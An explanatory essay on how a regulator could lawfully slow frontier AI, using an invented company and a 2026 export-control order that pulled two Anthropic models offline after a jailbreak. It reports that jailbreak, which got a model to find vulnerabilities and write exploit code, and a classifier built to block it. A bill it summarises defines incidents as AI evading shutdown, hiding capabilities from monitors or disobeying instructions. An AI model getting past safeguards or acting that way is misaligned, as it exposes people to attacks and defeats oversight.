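# The scope and legal authority of a regulator that slows advanced AI development

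## Delaying, directing and holding a technology

A government could try to give a regulator the power to slow advanced AI development and no other power over it. The regulator could make a company wait, but it could not decide what the company built, which customers it served, or who kept the finished system. Officials in other fields have similar powers. Competition authorities can make two companies wait before they merge, and drug agencies can delay a clinical trial. Whether this kind of power would work for AI depends a good deal on what an official can ask for in return for ending the wait.

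Much of the recent pressure to slow down comes from inside the industry. On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research itself, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that society "may need the option to buy time". No company or country wants to slow down alone, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing that research. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stressed that they were asking for the option to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter.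 One tally that thezvi reprinted put the signatories at about 4% of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google AI staff, though they included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks the danger is far greater than the letter's wording suggests, complained that "strengthen oversight" sounds nice without solving anything. The signatories left open who would hold the tools and what else the holder could do with them.

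### One training run, three powers

Larkfield, an invented company, plans to start training a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day) on 1 March.

*Delay power* is the authority to postpone or suspend an activity without choosing what the company does instead. For example, a regulator might order an AI company, Larkfield, to wait until 1 June before training a model, a delay of three months. Larkfield can then train the model it had planned, train a different one, or drop the project and spend the money on something else.

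*Directing power* is authority to tell a developer what to build, how to build it or whom to serve. Suppose that in June the regulator lets Larkfield start, provided it removes virology papers from the training data, uses a training method that officials prefer, and sells the model only to hospitals and banks. These conditions barely change the schedule set by the first order, but officials will have partly shaped the resulting model.

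In the autumn the finished model turns out to be much better at breaking into computer networks than anyone expected. The regulator orders Larkfield to move the model weights, the learned numbers that together with the model's architecture make up the trained system, to a government data centre. Officials there decide which ministries and firms may run it. The state now has *custody*, meaning possession of an AI system or control over who may use it and for what. Larkfield may keep its name on the product, but it no longer makes the important decisions about it. Custody has advocates. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, describe Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" essays as a proposal that the US government eventually bar private companies from the most transformative systems and pay for a state-run project modelled on the Manhattan Project.

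The lines between these powers are sometimes unclear. An order not to sell to foreign buyers is direction, but a standing right to approve each buyer amounts to custody, even if the weights never leave Larkfield's own servers. Conditions can also be hard to classify, because requiring Larkfield to show that the risk is below a set level leaves the engineering to the company, while requiring a particular method does not. OpenAI seems to have had this difference in mind in *People must remain in control of the future*, its statement of 30 November 2026. The statement proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new capability threshold, under standards loose enough to accommodate different technical approaches.

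### The argument for a power only to postpone

The argument starts from the claim that directing a technology takes more knowledge than delaying it. An official who directs Larkfield's training has to know which of several designs is safer, and the field's own experts disagree about that. An official who can only postpone has to judge only whether the company has shown enough evidence of safety. If nobody can tell, "not yet" is at least a coherent answer, whereas an official who cannot tell which design is safer should not be choosing one. Mistakes also have different consequences. A safe model that is wrongly delayed arrives late, but if the regulator orders a flawed design, Larkfield and every other company under the same order will build in the flaw, and nobody will have an alternative to compare it against.

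A regulator could be bribed or pressured by a president. If it only has the power to delay, a bad official can still hurt a company or favour its rival, but cannot take the model or use it against the president's opponents. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, raised the underlying worry about one recent plan for slowing AI. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reported his view that the regulator is the plan's single point of failure, because the plan has pages on aligning AI with human interests and nothing on aligning the officials in charge. A delay-only regulator is one answer to his objection, since its officials have less power to misuse.

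The plan he was attacking is fairly close to that design in one respect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, rejects a pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants Congress to legislate a slower pace. Under his main proposal, a waiting period, a company that has trained a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities could not use it to improve future frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days. No official would pick an architecture or a customer, and people would have some time to study the new model before it is used to build its successor.

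A regulator that only delays a technology can manage with less expertise than one that designs it, but it still needs people who can interpret the evidence. Under Amodei's proposal, someone has to decide which models count as significantly more capable, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. He would also give the government a separate power to block releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports that power, arguing that companies cannot weigh their own risks and benefits fairly, but he sees no way to avoid contested judgement calls given the current science of risk assessment. OpenAI's proposal would measure progress mainly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, but OpenAI also expects that applying the standards will take "some degree of judgment".

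### What a company will pay to stop waiting

The main objection to a regulator that slows advanced AI development is that its power to decide when a company may proceed also lets it bargain over how the company proceeds.

Say that each day of waiting costs Larkfield $3 million, and that the regulator may hold the training run for up to 90 days but can release it sooner. Congress never gave the regulator any authority over training data. One afternoon an official remarks that the file would probably move faster without the virology papers. Larkfield compares two numbers: the full wait would cost it $270 million, and filtering the data would cost perhaps $20 million. It filters the data. More generally, to avoid the wait a company will accept any change that costs it less than

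*c* × *D*

where *c* is the cost of a day's delay and *D* is the number of days that the official can add or take away at will.

*D* measures only the delay that an official can add or remove. If Congress fixes the wait at 90 days for everybody and no official can change it, *D* is zero and the official has nothing to trade, however much the wait hurts. A regulator that can extend a ten-day hold to a year without giving reasons has far more leverage, because it controls 355 days at $3 million each, or a little over $1 billion. The objection is therefore to discretion, the room that a law leaves an official to decide differently in different cases. Under Amodei's waiting period, an agency gets no leverage from the fixed days but plenty from its right to extend them. Removing discretion has its own drawback, since a rigid wait treats a harmless model and an alarming one alike.

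Something like the Larkfield example may already have happened. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had to postpone GPT-5.6's general release and offer limited tiers of access instead. Officials had found that the model had abilities like those that led them to restrict exports of two Anthropic models, which then went offline for several weeks. Whether officials demanded the tiers or OpenAI offered them, a question about when to release the model led to restrictions on who could use what. Merger review and drug trials provide a longer record of trades between timing and restrictions.

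Companies bargain too, since an official who can delay everyone can usually let someone go ahead. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the US administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

Some of these bargains may be good ones, and Larkfield's model may be safer without the virology papers. But the legislature never voted for the change, and a judge is unlikely to review an agreement that a company accepted to save 90 days.

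### Delay has costs, and winners

A second objection is that delaying a technology is itself a choice about who benefits and who is harmed. In an August report on the July letter, the Washington think tank IFP lists faster economic growth and new cures among the possible benefits of more advanced AI, and warns that a decision to slow down should not be taken lightly. Patients who would have lived with an earlier treatment are harmed by a delay, though they never know it.

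A company that delays training on its own lets its rivals gain on it. In late November Anthropic disclosed that it had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial", because only a few months usually separate the leading US companies and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six months to a year. Google had released four frontier models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker. A regulator that stops every domestic company at once prevents them from gaining on one another, though foreign developers still catch up. Such a regulator also protects whichever company already has the best product on sale, since challengers have to wait before they can train a better one.

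How much a delay slows AI development depends heavily on which activity it stops, and a short wait on one activity can do more than a longer wait on another. Lifland ran both of Anthropic's own measures through a forecasting model. In the model, the six-week training delay, with other research continuing, pushed back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, which he suspects is slightly too low. Anthropic has also barred itself from using a new frontier model in research on more capable models for 14 days. That rule delayed the full automation of AI research by about two weeks when it was kept up throughout the period of rapid progress. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days delayed it by about two months, and delayed the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These results come from one group's model and carry wide uncertainty, and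 the group wants a much longer slowdown.

Choosing where to slow AI development therefore also shapes the technology. Chips that cannot be used to train a new model can run existing models for customers instead (called inference), and researchers who cannot work on one project will work on another. IFP intends this shift. It proposes defining "pacing" as incentives to move computing and talent away from the riskiest automated research and towards inference, new applications and safety work, and it argues that innovation overall need not slow down. This is a reasonable aim, but an agency that chooses where resources should go, as well as what to restrict, is already directing the technology, if gently.

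A ban on release alone would let Larkfield keep the most advanced AI to itself, using its best model internally while the public used last year's. The ban would not give the state custody of any model. IFP lists a widening gap between internal and public models among the ways power could concentrate in a single company.

### Where the authority comes from

In the United States a regulator has only the powers that Congress delegates to it by statute. The president can tell agencies how to use those powers but cannot create new ones. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary process for companies to share new models with the government before release. The Week's *Can we really put the brakes on AI development?* quotes a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, who pointed out that an executive order lasts only as long as the administration that issued it. The Department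 of Homeland Security will gain the power to order slowdowns or shutdowns only if Congress passes the bill described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

An agency cannot expand its own authority, because it would then be making law that no elected body had voted for. It can read old statutes broadly, though, and most disputes arise from such readings. A company that objects can ask a court to decide whether the statute authorises the order. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, federal judges decide for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to the agency's reading. Under the major questions doctrine, they also require clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of vast economic or political significance, which would very probably include an order halting frontier training across the industry.

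The member states of the European Union give it powers by treaty, and it legislates within those powers. The European Commission enforces the EU AI Act with the tools the Act gives it, and can update some details of the Act where the legislators have authorised it to. International law rests on consent, so a treaty binds the states that join it. A body set up by treaty has the powers its members gave it, and any others that the International Court of Justice finds its duties necessarily imply.

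None of these limits prevents lawmakers from expanding a delay-only regulator's powers through a later statute or treaty amendment. Lawmakers also face pressure to write the original law loosely. Winter and Bullock want governments to build flexible authority before they need it, with definitions that officials can update faster than a legislature could, because AI changes within months. They have a point that fixed definitions can become obsolete, but officials could also use the power to update definitions to extend their own authority.

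### Six questions

Six questions test whether a power is limited to delay. They apply equally to merger rules, treaties and AI bills, and Amodei's proposals are a convenient first example.

1. **What triggers the order?** A number that anyone can check, such as the compute (the amount of processing) used in training, leaves officials little room. A finding of "unacceptable risk", the trigger for Amodei's blocking power, leaves a great deal.

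2. **What may it forbid?** Stopping a training run is different from stopping a release, or from switching off a system that people already rely on. Amodei's waiting period covers one use of a finished model. His blocking power reaches training, internal use and release.

3. **May the regulator grant exemptions or attach conditions?** Much of the bargaining enters here. Anthropic's own 14-day rule exempts alignment, security and safety work, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company draws that line for itself. If an agency drew it instead, officials would be sorting research projects into permitted and forbidden ones, which is a mild form of direction.

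4. **What ends it?** A date ends an order without anyone's consent. A stated condition ends it if a company can actually meet the condition. If the order ends only when an official feels satisfied, it may never end. One OpenAI employee signed the July letter while promising to resist "a bureaucratic hell of endless unachievable gates to proceed".

5. **Who reviews it?** Speed matters as much as independence, since a court that takes a year is little help against a 90-day hold. Amodei asks for "a well-defined administrative process". That would make secret or arbitrary orders harder, though an agency's own procedure is a weaker check than an outside judge.

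6. **What does the regulator come to possess?** Amodei wants mandatory testing by government agencies or by organisations they license, and outside evaluators inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. Access falls short of custody so long as the evaluators cannot copy the weights or decide who uses the model. Still, an agency with a file on the weaknesses of every frontier model would hold something that plenty of people would like to steal.

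### December 2026

Since the July letter, companies have started to slow down voluntarily. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and Anthropic is holding its next training run until January. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic can verify its schedule and that Anthropic alone decides when to resume. Congress could regulate such pauses by law. Democrats take control of both houses in January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate by the count of Lau and colleagues. Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill must still survive the president's veto. With every member voting, an override would take about 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate.

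## The Commerce Department order against two Anthropic models

The US government has already taken a frontier model off the market without a new law from Congress. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad, to bar foreigners from using two models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic responded by switching both off for everyone. By the end of the month, officials had chosen which organisations could use one of the models and had worked with Anthropic on a new filter for the other.

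### From release to recall

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, while Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 automatically passed certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic accepted that this would also catch some legitimate work.

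At 5:21 p.m. on the Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by NewsTimes, describes its terms. Anthropic now needed a licence to export either model or give any "foreign person" access, anywhere in the world, "until further notice". Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties for non-compliance. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, except permanent residents, and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. American customers in the United States could lawfully have kept using Fable 5.

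That customer lost access anyway, because Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to ensure compliance, as it announced the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order had taken effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Checking people at the login page would not have been enough. The law firm Greenberg Traurig pointed out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that companies build models into internal tools and automated software, where a foreign contractor's request may reach a model unnoticed. The MP Tom Tugendhat complained that British hospitals and companies lost access overnight in the middle of research.

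The government lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 US institutions to have Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He listed the institutions in an annex and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's from the licence requirement. He did not mention Fable 5. On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

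For those last four days, officials decided by name which organisations could regain access to Mythos 5. They had custody of the model in the sense that they controlled who could use it, although Anthropic kept the weights. Officials seem to have cared about the choice of customers in its own right. Semafor had earlier reported US concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

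### Why officials acted

The immediate cause was a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards, that Amazon researchers had found for Fable 5. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, telephoned the Treasury Secretary about it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Accounts of what happened next differ. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said that the White House asked Amodei to patch or withdraw Fable 5 and that he declined. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", while a source close to Anthropic said that officials gave no details in their first call, only a request to take the model down within 90 minutes, and that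 the company never refused to fix anything. Another official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort" after hours of begging, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

One official gave a different reason, telling Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own defences, perhaps for a few weeks (*Scoop*, 2026). That reason would justify only a delay, with Fable 5 returning unchanged once government networks were ready. A restriction based on a jailbreak would last until the company repaired the model or officials changed their minds. Fortune (2026) reported that by late June officials were telling Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once their security concerns had been addressed, and that the negotiations centred on safeguards.

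Anthropic also disputed that the jailbreak was serious. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic later reported that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Officials, however, told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Anthropic's account is easier to check because it names the models, but Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a strong interest in getting its product back. On release day, Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute wrote that his team had jailbroken Fable 5 within a few hours and had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak,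 which unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Anthropic replied that nobody had yet completed a universal jailbreak.

No law or published standard set out how bad a jailbreak had to be before the government could act, so Anthropic could not have known in advance what would trigger the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call", S&P Global (2026) reported. He said assessing models was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications, but Kessler said a letter of this kind did not need their approval.

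Anthropic has since proposed a scale for scoring jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would measure how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily someone could find it. A future regulator could use such a score as a trigger that outsiders can check, though the companies it regulates would have designed the scale.

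### What Anthropic changed to get Fable 5 back

The main technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic trained it "working closely with the government". The company reported that the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time and sends the request to Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which made the product slightly worse for ordinary customers.

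Anthropic said in a post on 30 June, the day Lutnick lifted the order, that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The law firm Steptoe also reported, in *The Weekly Inference*, that Commerce's AI lab tested the new filter. Lutnick wrote that his department had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. If CAISI's researchers did think that highly of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the model had to be taken down. But their opinion reached the public through Anthropic, which had a strong interest in repeating it.

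Lutnick also attached conditions. DW listed three from a letter that Reuters had seen: Anthropic would look for security risks and fix them, cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic published a longer list of commitments, promising designated agencies expanded early access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work with government testers, threat reports ahead of publication, and a "significant" amount of compute for government research.

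The stop order did turn into direction, at least in part. Nobody has published a government demand for the classifier, and Anthropic may have offered it. Either way, the company was in a weak bargaining position. It had filed for a stock-market listing weeks earlier, at a valuation above $900 billion, and its best product was off sale with no date for its return. Like Larkfield, Anthropic faced a wait that officials could lengthen or end at will, and a filter that annoyed some programmers was a small concession by comparison. The Next Web, in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, interpreted the conditions as what Anthropic had to accept to get back online.

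The promise about future models goes furthest beyond delay, since it applies to systems that did not exist when Lutnick sent his first letter. Commerce got earlier access and a supply of compute, and it can still threaten to bring the controls back, but it did not get the weights of either model.

### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers civilian goods, software and technology with possible military uses. The department's detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations, allow it to send a company an is-informed letter, a private notice that the company now needs a licence for something it could previously export without one. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce usually uses these letters to tell makers of chips or chipmaking equipment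 that they need a licence to deal with particular customers, often in China, and a public rule sometimes follows. Anthropic's letter was broader than any earlier one.

Lutnick cited two provisions. Under 15 C.F.R. 744.22, Commerce may require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be diverted to military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for citing this provision. But it questioned the scope of the order, which applied to every foreigner in every country, whatever they were doing. The risk of diversion to Russian or Chinese military intelligence does not easily justify cutting off a Canadian programmer, for example.

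The second provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an is-informed letter is one way to impose them. But the same section first requires several departments to jointly identify those technologies, with public notice and a chance to comment. When asked about approval, Kessler discussed the letter but did not explain how the government had completed this earlier step for frontier models.

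Both provisions also require an export, and this is the most disputed part of the order. If an engineer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to find a bug in her code, her question goes to a data centre, the model generates a reply there, and the text is sent back to her. The weights stay in the data centre, so it is not obvious that anyone has exported a model to her.

If she makes the same request during a visit to Seattle, nothing crosses a border. In such cases Commerce relies on the "deemed export" rule, which treats a company's release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. A typical example is showing secret blueprints to a visiting engineer. To apply the rule to Fable 5, Commerce has to establish two things.

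Commerce must show that the model is "technology", which the regulations define as information required to develop, produce or use some item. Mayer Brown noted that Lutnick's letter never identified the item. The firm also thought this would be the first time Commerce had treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

The department must also show that there was a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reviews earlier department statements that make that harder to show. In a 2016 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not one either, because it reveals nothing. A Fable user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. The bureau had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners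 use software remotely was not an export so long as no technology or source code was transferred. Those opinions were still on its website when Lutnick wrote.

Commerce's best reply is that access to a model allows distillation, in which someone sends the model an enormous number of questions and trains a second model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers let a rival reproduce much of the model, access may release the technology, though slowly. Harvard Law Review responds that the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. The order also treated all users alike, although the distillation argument still has some force against a laboratory that sends millions of queries and very little against an engineer who needs help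 with one bug.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested avoiding the problem by treating individual answers as the technology. If Fable 5 gives someone information needed to build a controlled item, that person has clearly received the technology. This approach might have supported a narrower order against particular kinds of output, but Lutnick required a licence for the models as a whole.

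The order had a stronger legal basis when applied to Anthropic's foreign staff who handle the weights directly, since seeing the weights probably does count as a release. If a laboratory employs many foreign researchers, an export order could therefore delay work on its next model as well as sales of the current one. But export law controls who receives a technology, so it would not stop a team of Americans from training a new model in Texas and using it themselves. A regulator that wanted to postpone that training would need some other power.

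Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown took the bill as a sign that the department lacks this power now, though legislators sometimes pass laws just to remove doubt.

Commerce could also have written a general rule. The Biden administration published one covering model weights in January 2025, and the Trump administration abandoned it that May. Mayer Brown suggested a temporary category in the export rules so that all developers would know which technical features worry the government. A rule like this would leave officials less room to single out one company. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Kessler's committee, complained that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters instead of transparent rules that apply equally.

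### The customer that sued

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access to Fable 5. The company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*, and asked the court to set the order aside. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, wondered what would stop officials from doing the same to OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

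In *Legion Legaltech v. United States*, the company argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, and that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials protected by another statute. The company dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, its lawyers' firm. The case will therefore not produce a final judgment on whether using a model is an export.

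An order that lasts 18 days is difficult for courts to review, and Congress made review harder by exempting decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which companies normally sue federal agencies. A challenger has to show that officials violated the Constitution or had no power to act; showing that they acted unreasonably is not enough. The company with the most at stake also may not want to sue. Anthropic was already fighting the government in court over the Pentagon's decision to blacklist it, but in June it was negotiating with the officials who could restore access to Fable 5. When Legion sued, Anthropic publicly thanked the administration for working to resolve the matter.

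### Two older emergency powers

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to fill defence orders before other orders, and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. The Act is usually used to increase production, but it could also slow a company down. Commerce's regulations under the Act allow directives that tell a business to stop making an item or to use a facility for something else. For example, an official might order the data centre Larkfield uses to spend six months on military work, leaving Larkfield without the chips to train its model. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the allocation power to keep masks and gloves in the country for American hospitals.

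The Defense Production Act is a poor fit for a regulator that is supposed only to delay, because officials using it direct what a facility does and for whom. Before the president can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must also find that it is scarce, critical and essential to defence, and that the military cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting that market. A desire to slow AI development does not meet this requirement because it is not a finding about supply. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Act for the opposite purpose, to compel Anthropic to provide its models.

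The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, or IEEPA, is the basis of most US sanctions. Once the president declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, he can block or prohibit many dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest. According to the Harvard Law Review, IEEPA goes further than export control in one useful respect, because the Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. It might therefore cover the engineer in Toronto without a dispute over what counts as a release. It would not naturally cover an American company that trains a model for American customers.

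IEEPA also has an exemption that the export rules lack, the Berman Amendment, which bars the president from using the act to restrict trade in "informational materials" such as books and films. It is unsettled whether a chatbot's answers qualify. The company can argue that they are words, but the Treasury's rules protect material that already exists, and a model writes each answer on request. Courts have applied the exemption to an online service. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on it to block the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok.

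### How clear the law must be

If Commerce repeated the June order against every frontier developer, the companies would invoke the major questions doctrine, which demands clear authorisation from Congress. Judges who apply the doctrine are suspicious when an agency claims a sweeping new power under an old statute that had never been used that way. An industry-wide order based on a new meaning of "release" would look much like such a claim. This argument would be harder to make against an order covering two models from one company, even with hundreds of millions of users.

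The Supreme Court's most recent guidance came in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided in February 2026. President Trump had used IEEPA to impose tariffs on imports from most of the world. The Act lets a president "regulate" imports but does not mention tariffs. The Court held, six to three, that the Act did not give him the power to impose them.

The six justices in the majority agreed on how to read the statute but split over the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for all six in concluding, from an ordinary reading, that a power to regulate imports does not include a power to tax them. Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part of his opinion that relied on the doctrine. Justice Kagan, with Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, thought the ordinary reading was enough and saw no need for the doctrine. Justice Kavanaugh, joined in dissent by Justices Thomas and Alito,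 argued that the doctrine does not belong in cases about foreign affairs.

That leaves three justices who applied the doctrine to a law about foreign trade, three who would keep it out of that field, and three who did not want to use it. An export order against an AI company would raise the same disagreement, because the government would call the order a matter of foreign affairs and national security, while the company would point to the customer in Ohio and call it regulation of American business.

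The part of the ruling that had a majority still gives a challenger some help. Six justices held a president to the ordinary meaning of a statute's words, even in an emergency he had declared, and a court could read "export" and "release" just as strictly. The ruling helps less against an outright ban under IEEPA, because Congress included the word "prohibit" in that Act.

### Power by request

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which was supposed to avoid licences, but ten days later Anthropic needed one. Under the order's voluntary process, developers may give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release and agree with officials on "trusted partners" who get it early. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported that the executive order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. Axios credits Sacks with securing this,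 because he feared that the biggest laboratories would end up controlling any licensing body.

OpenAI was the first important user of the voluntary process. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly released Mythos 5, it released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners. OpenAI, whose main competitor had just lost two products for a fortnight, said it had limited the release at the government's request and called this a "short-term step" towards wider availability. Commerce issued no order, so a customer like Legion had nothing to challenge.

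Democratic congressman Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could make the next laboratory come forward. Kessler replied that any company tempted to skip the process in the executive order now knows that the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the spread of its models. That process is legally voluntary, but Kessler was describing a penalty for not taking part.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed another such agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press, and no court can enforce it. Gizmodo reported that on 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new Super Intelligence Force. The appointment creates no power to stop a training run or a release. If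 a company refuses the Force's request to wait, only an agency with statutory authority can order it to do so, and Commerce is the only such agency that has stopped a frontier model so far.

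## Bills in Congress for shutdown orders and a training pause

Three bills in Congress would let the federal government stop a frontier model without calling its use an export. House members introduced two on 23 July 2026, and the third reached both chambers in late September. None has become law. Any bill that this Congress has not passed will lapse when it ends on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. They have some reason to do so, because each bill has at least one lead sponsor from the party that is about to control both houses.

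### An order to switch off a model

Of the three bills before the U.S. Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) deals most directly with a model that has already misbehaved. The bill, H.R. 9917, is sponsored by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It covers AI systems whose developers used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would have to require these companies to keep the technical means to stop inference, cut off users and shut the system down.

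A company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after learning of one. An incident occurs when a system interferes with a lawful shutdown, hides a capability or an action from a monitoring mechanism, or does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage. A "loss-of-control scenario" also counts. After determining that an incident has occurred, the secretary of homeland security may order the company to take "proportionate" action, which could mean a slowdown or a full shutdown, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. A company could be fined up to $20 million a day for disobeying the order and up to $2 million a day for other violations.

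Loss of control is a much vaguer trigger than deaths or dollars, which officials and companies can both count. It covers any case where a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, including by disobeying an instruction in a "high-stakes context". If a hospital assistant built on a frontier model moved patients' appointments after staff told it not to, that might qualify. The secretary could probably find such a trigger in most weeks, so the main limit on the order would be the requirement that it be proportionate.

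The secretary must also update the definitions of a covered company and a covered system every year, and may consider any factor that seems relevant. The secretary could therefore lower the $100 million threshold without new legislation, but could not change the list of incidents.

An order can also cut off some users while leaving the model running. After an incident, the secretary may order the company to suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the secretary has identified as a risk, even one as minor as a breach of the company's own terms of service. The secretary would then be deciding who may use a frontier model, which is a limited form of custody.

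The Kill Switch Act sets no time limit on a shutdown order and no condition for lifting it. The company gets a hearing before a fine but not before a shutdown. It has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, while the order stays in force. The secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

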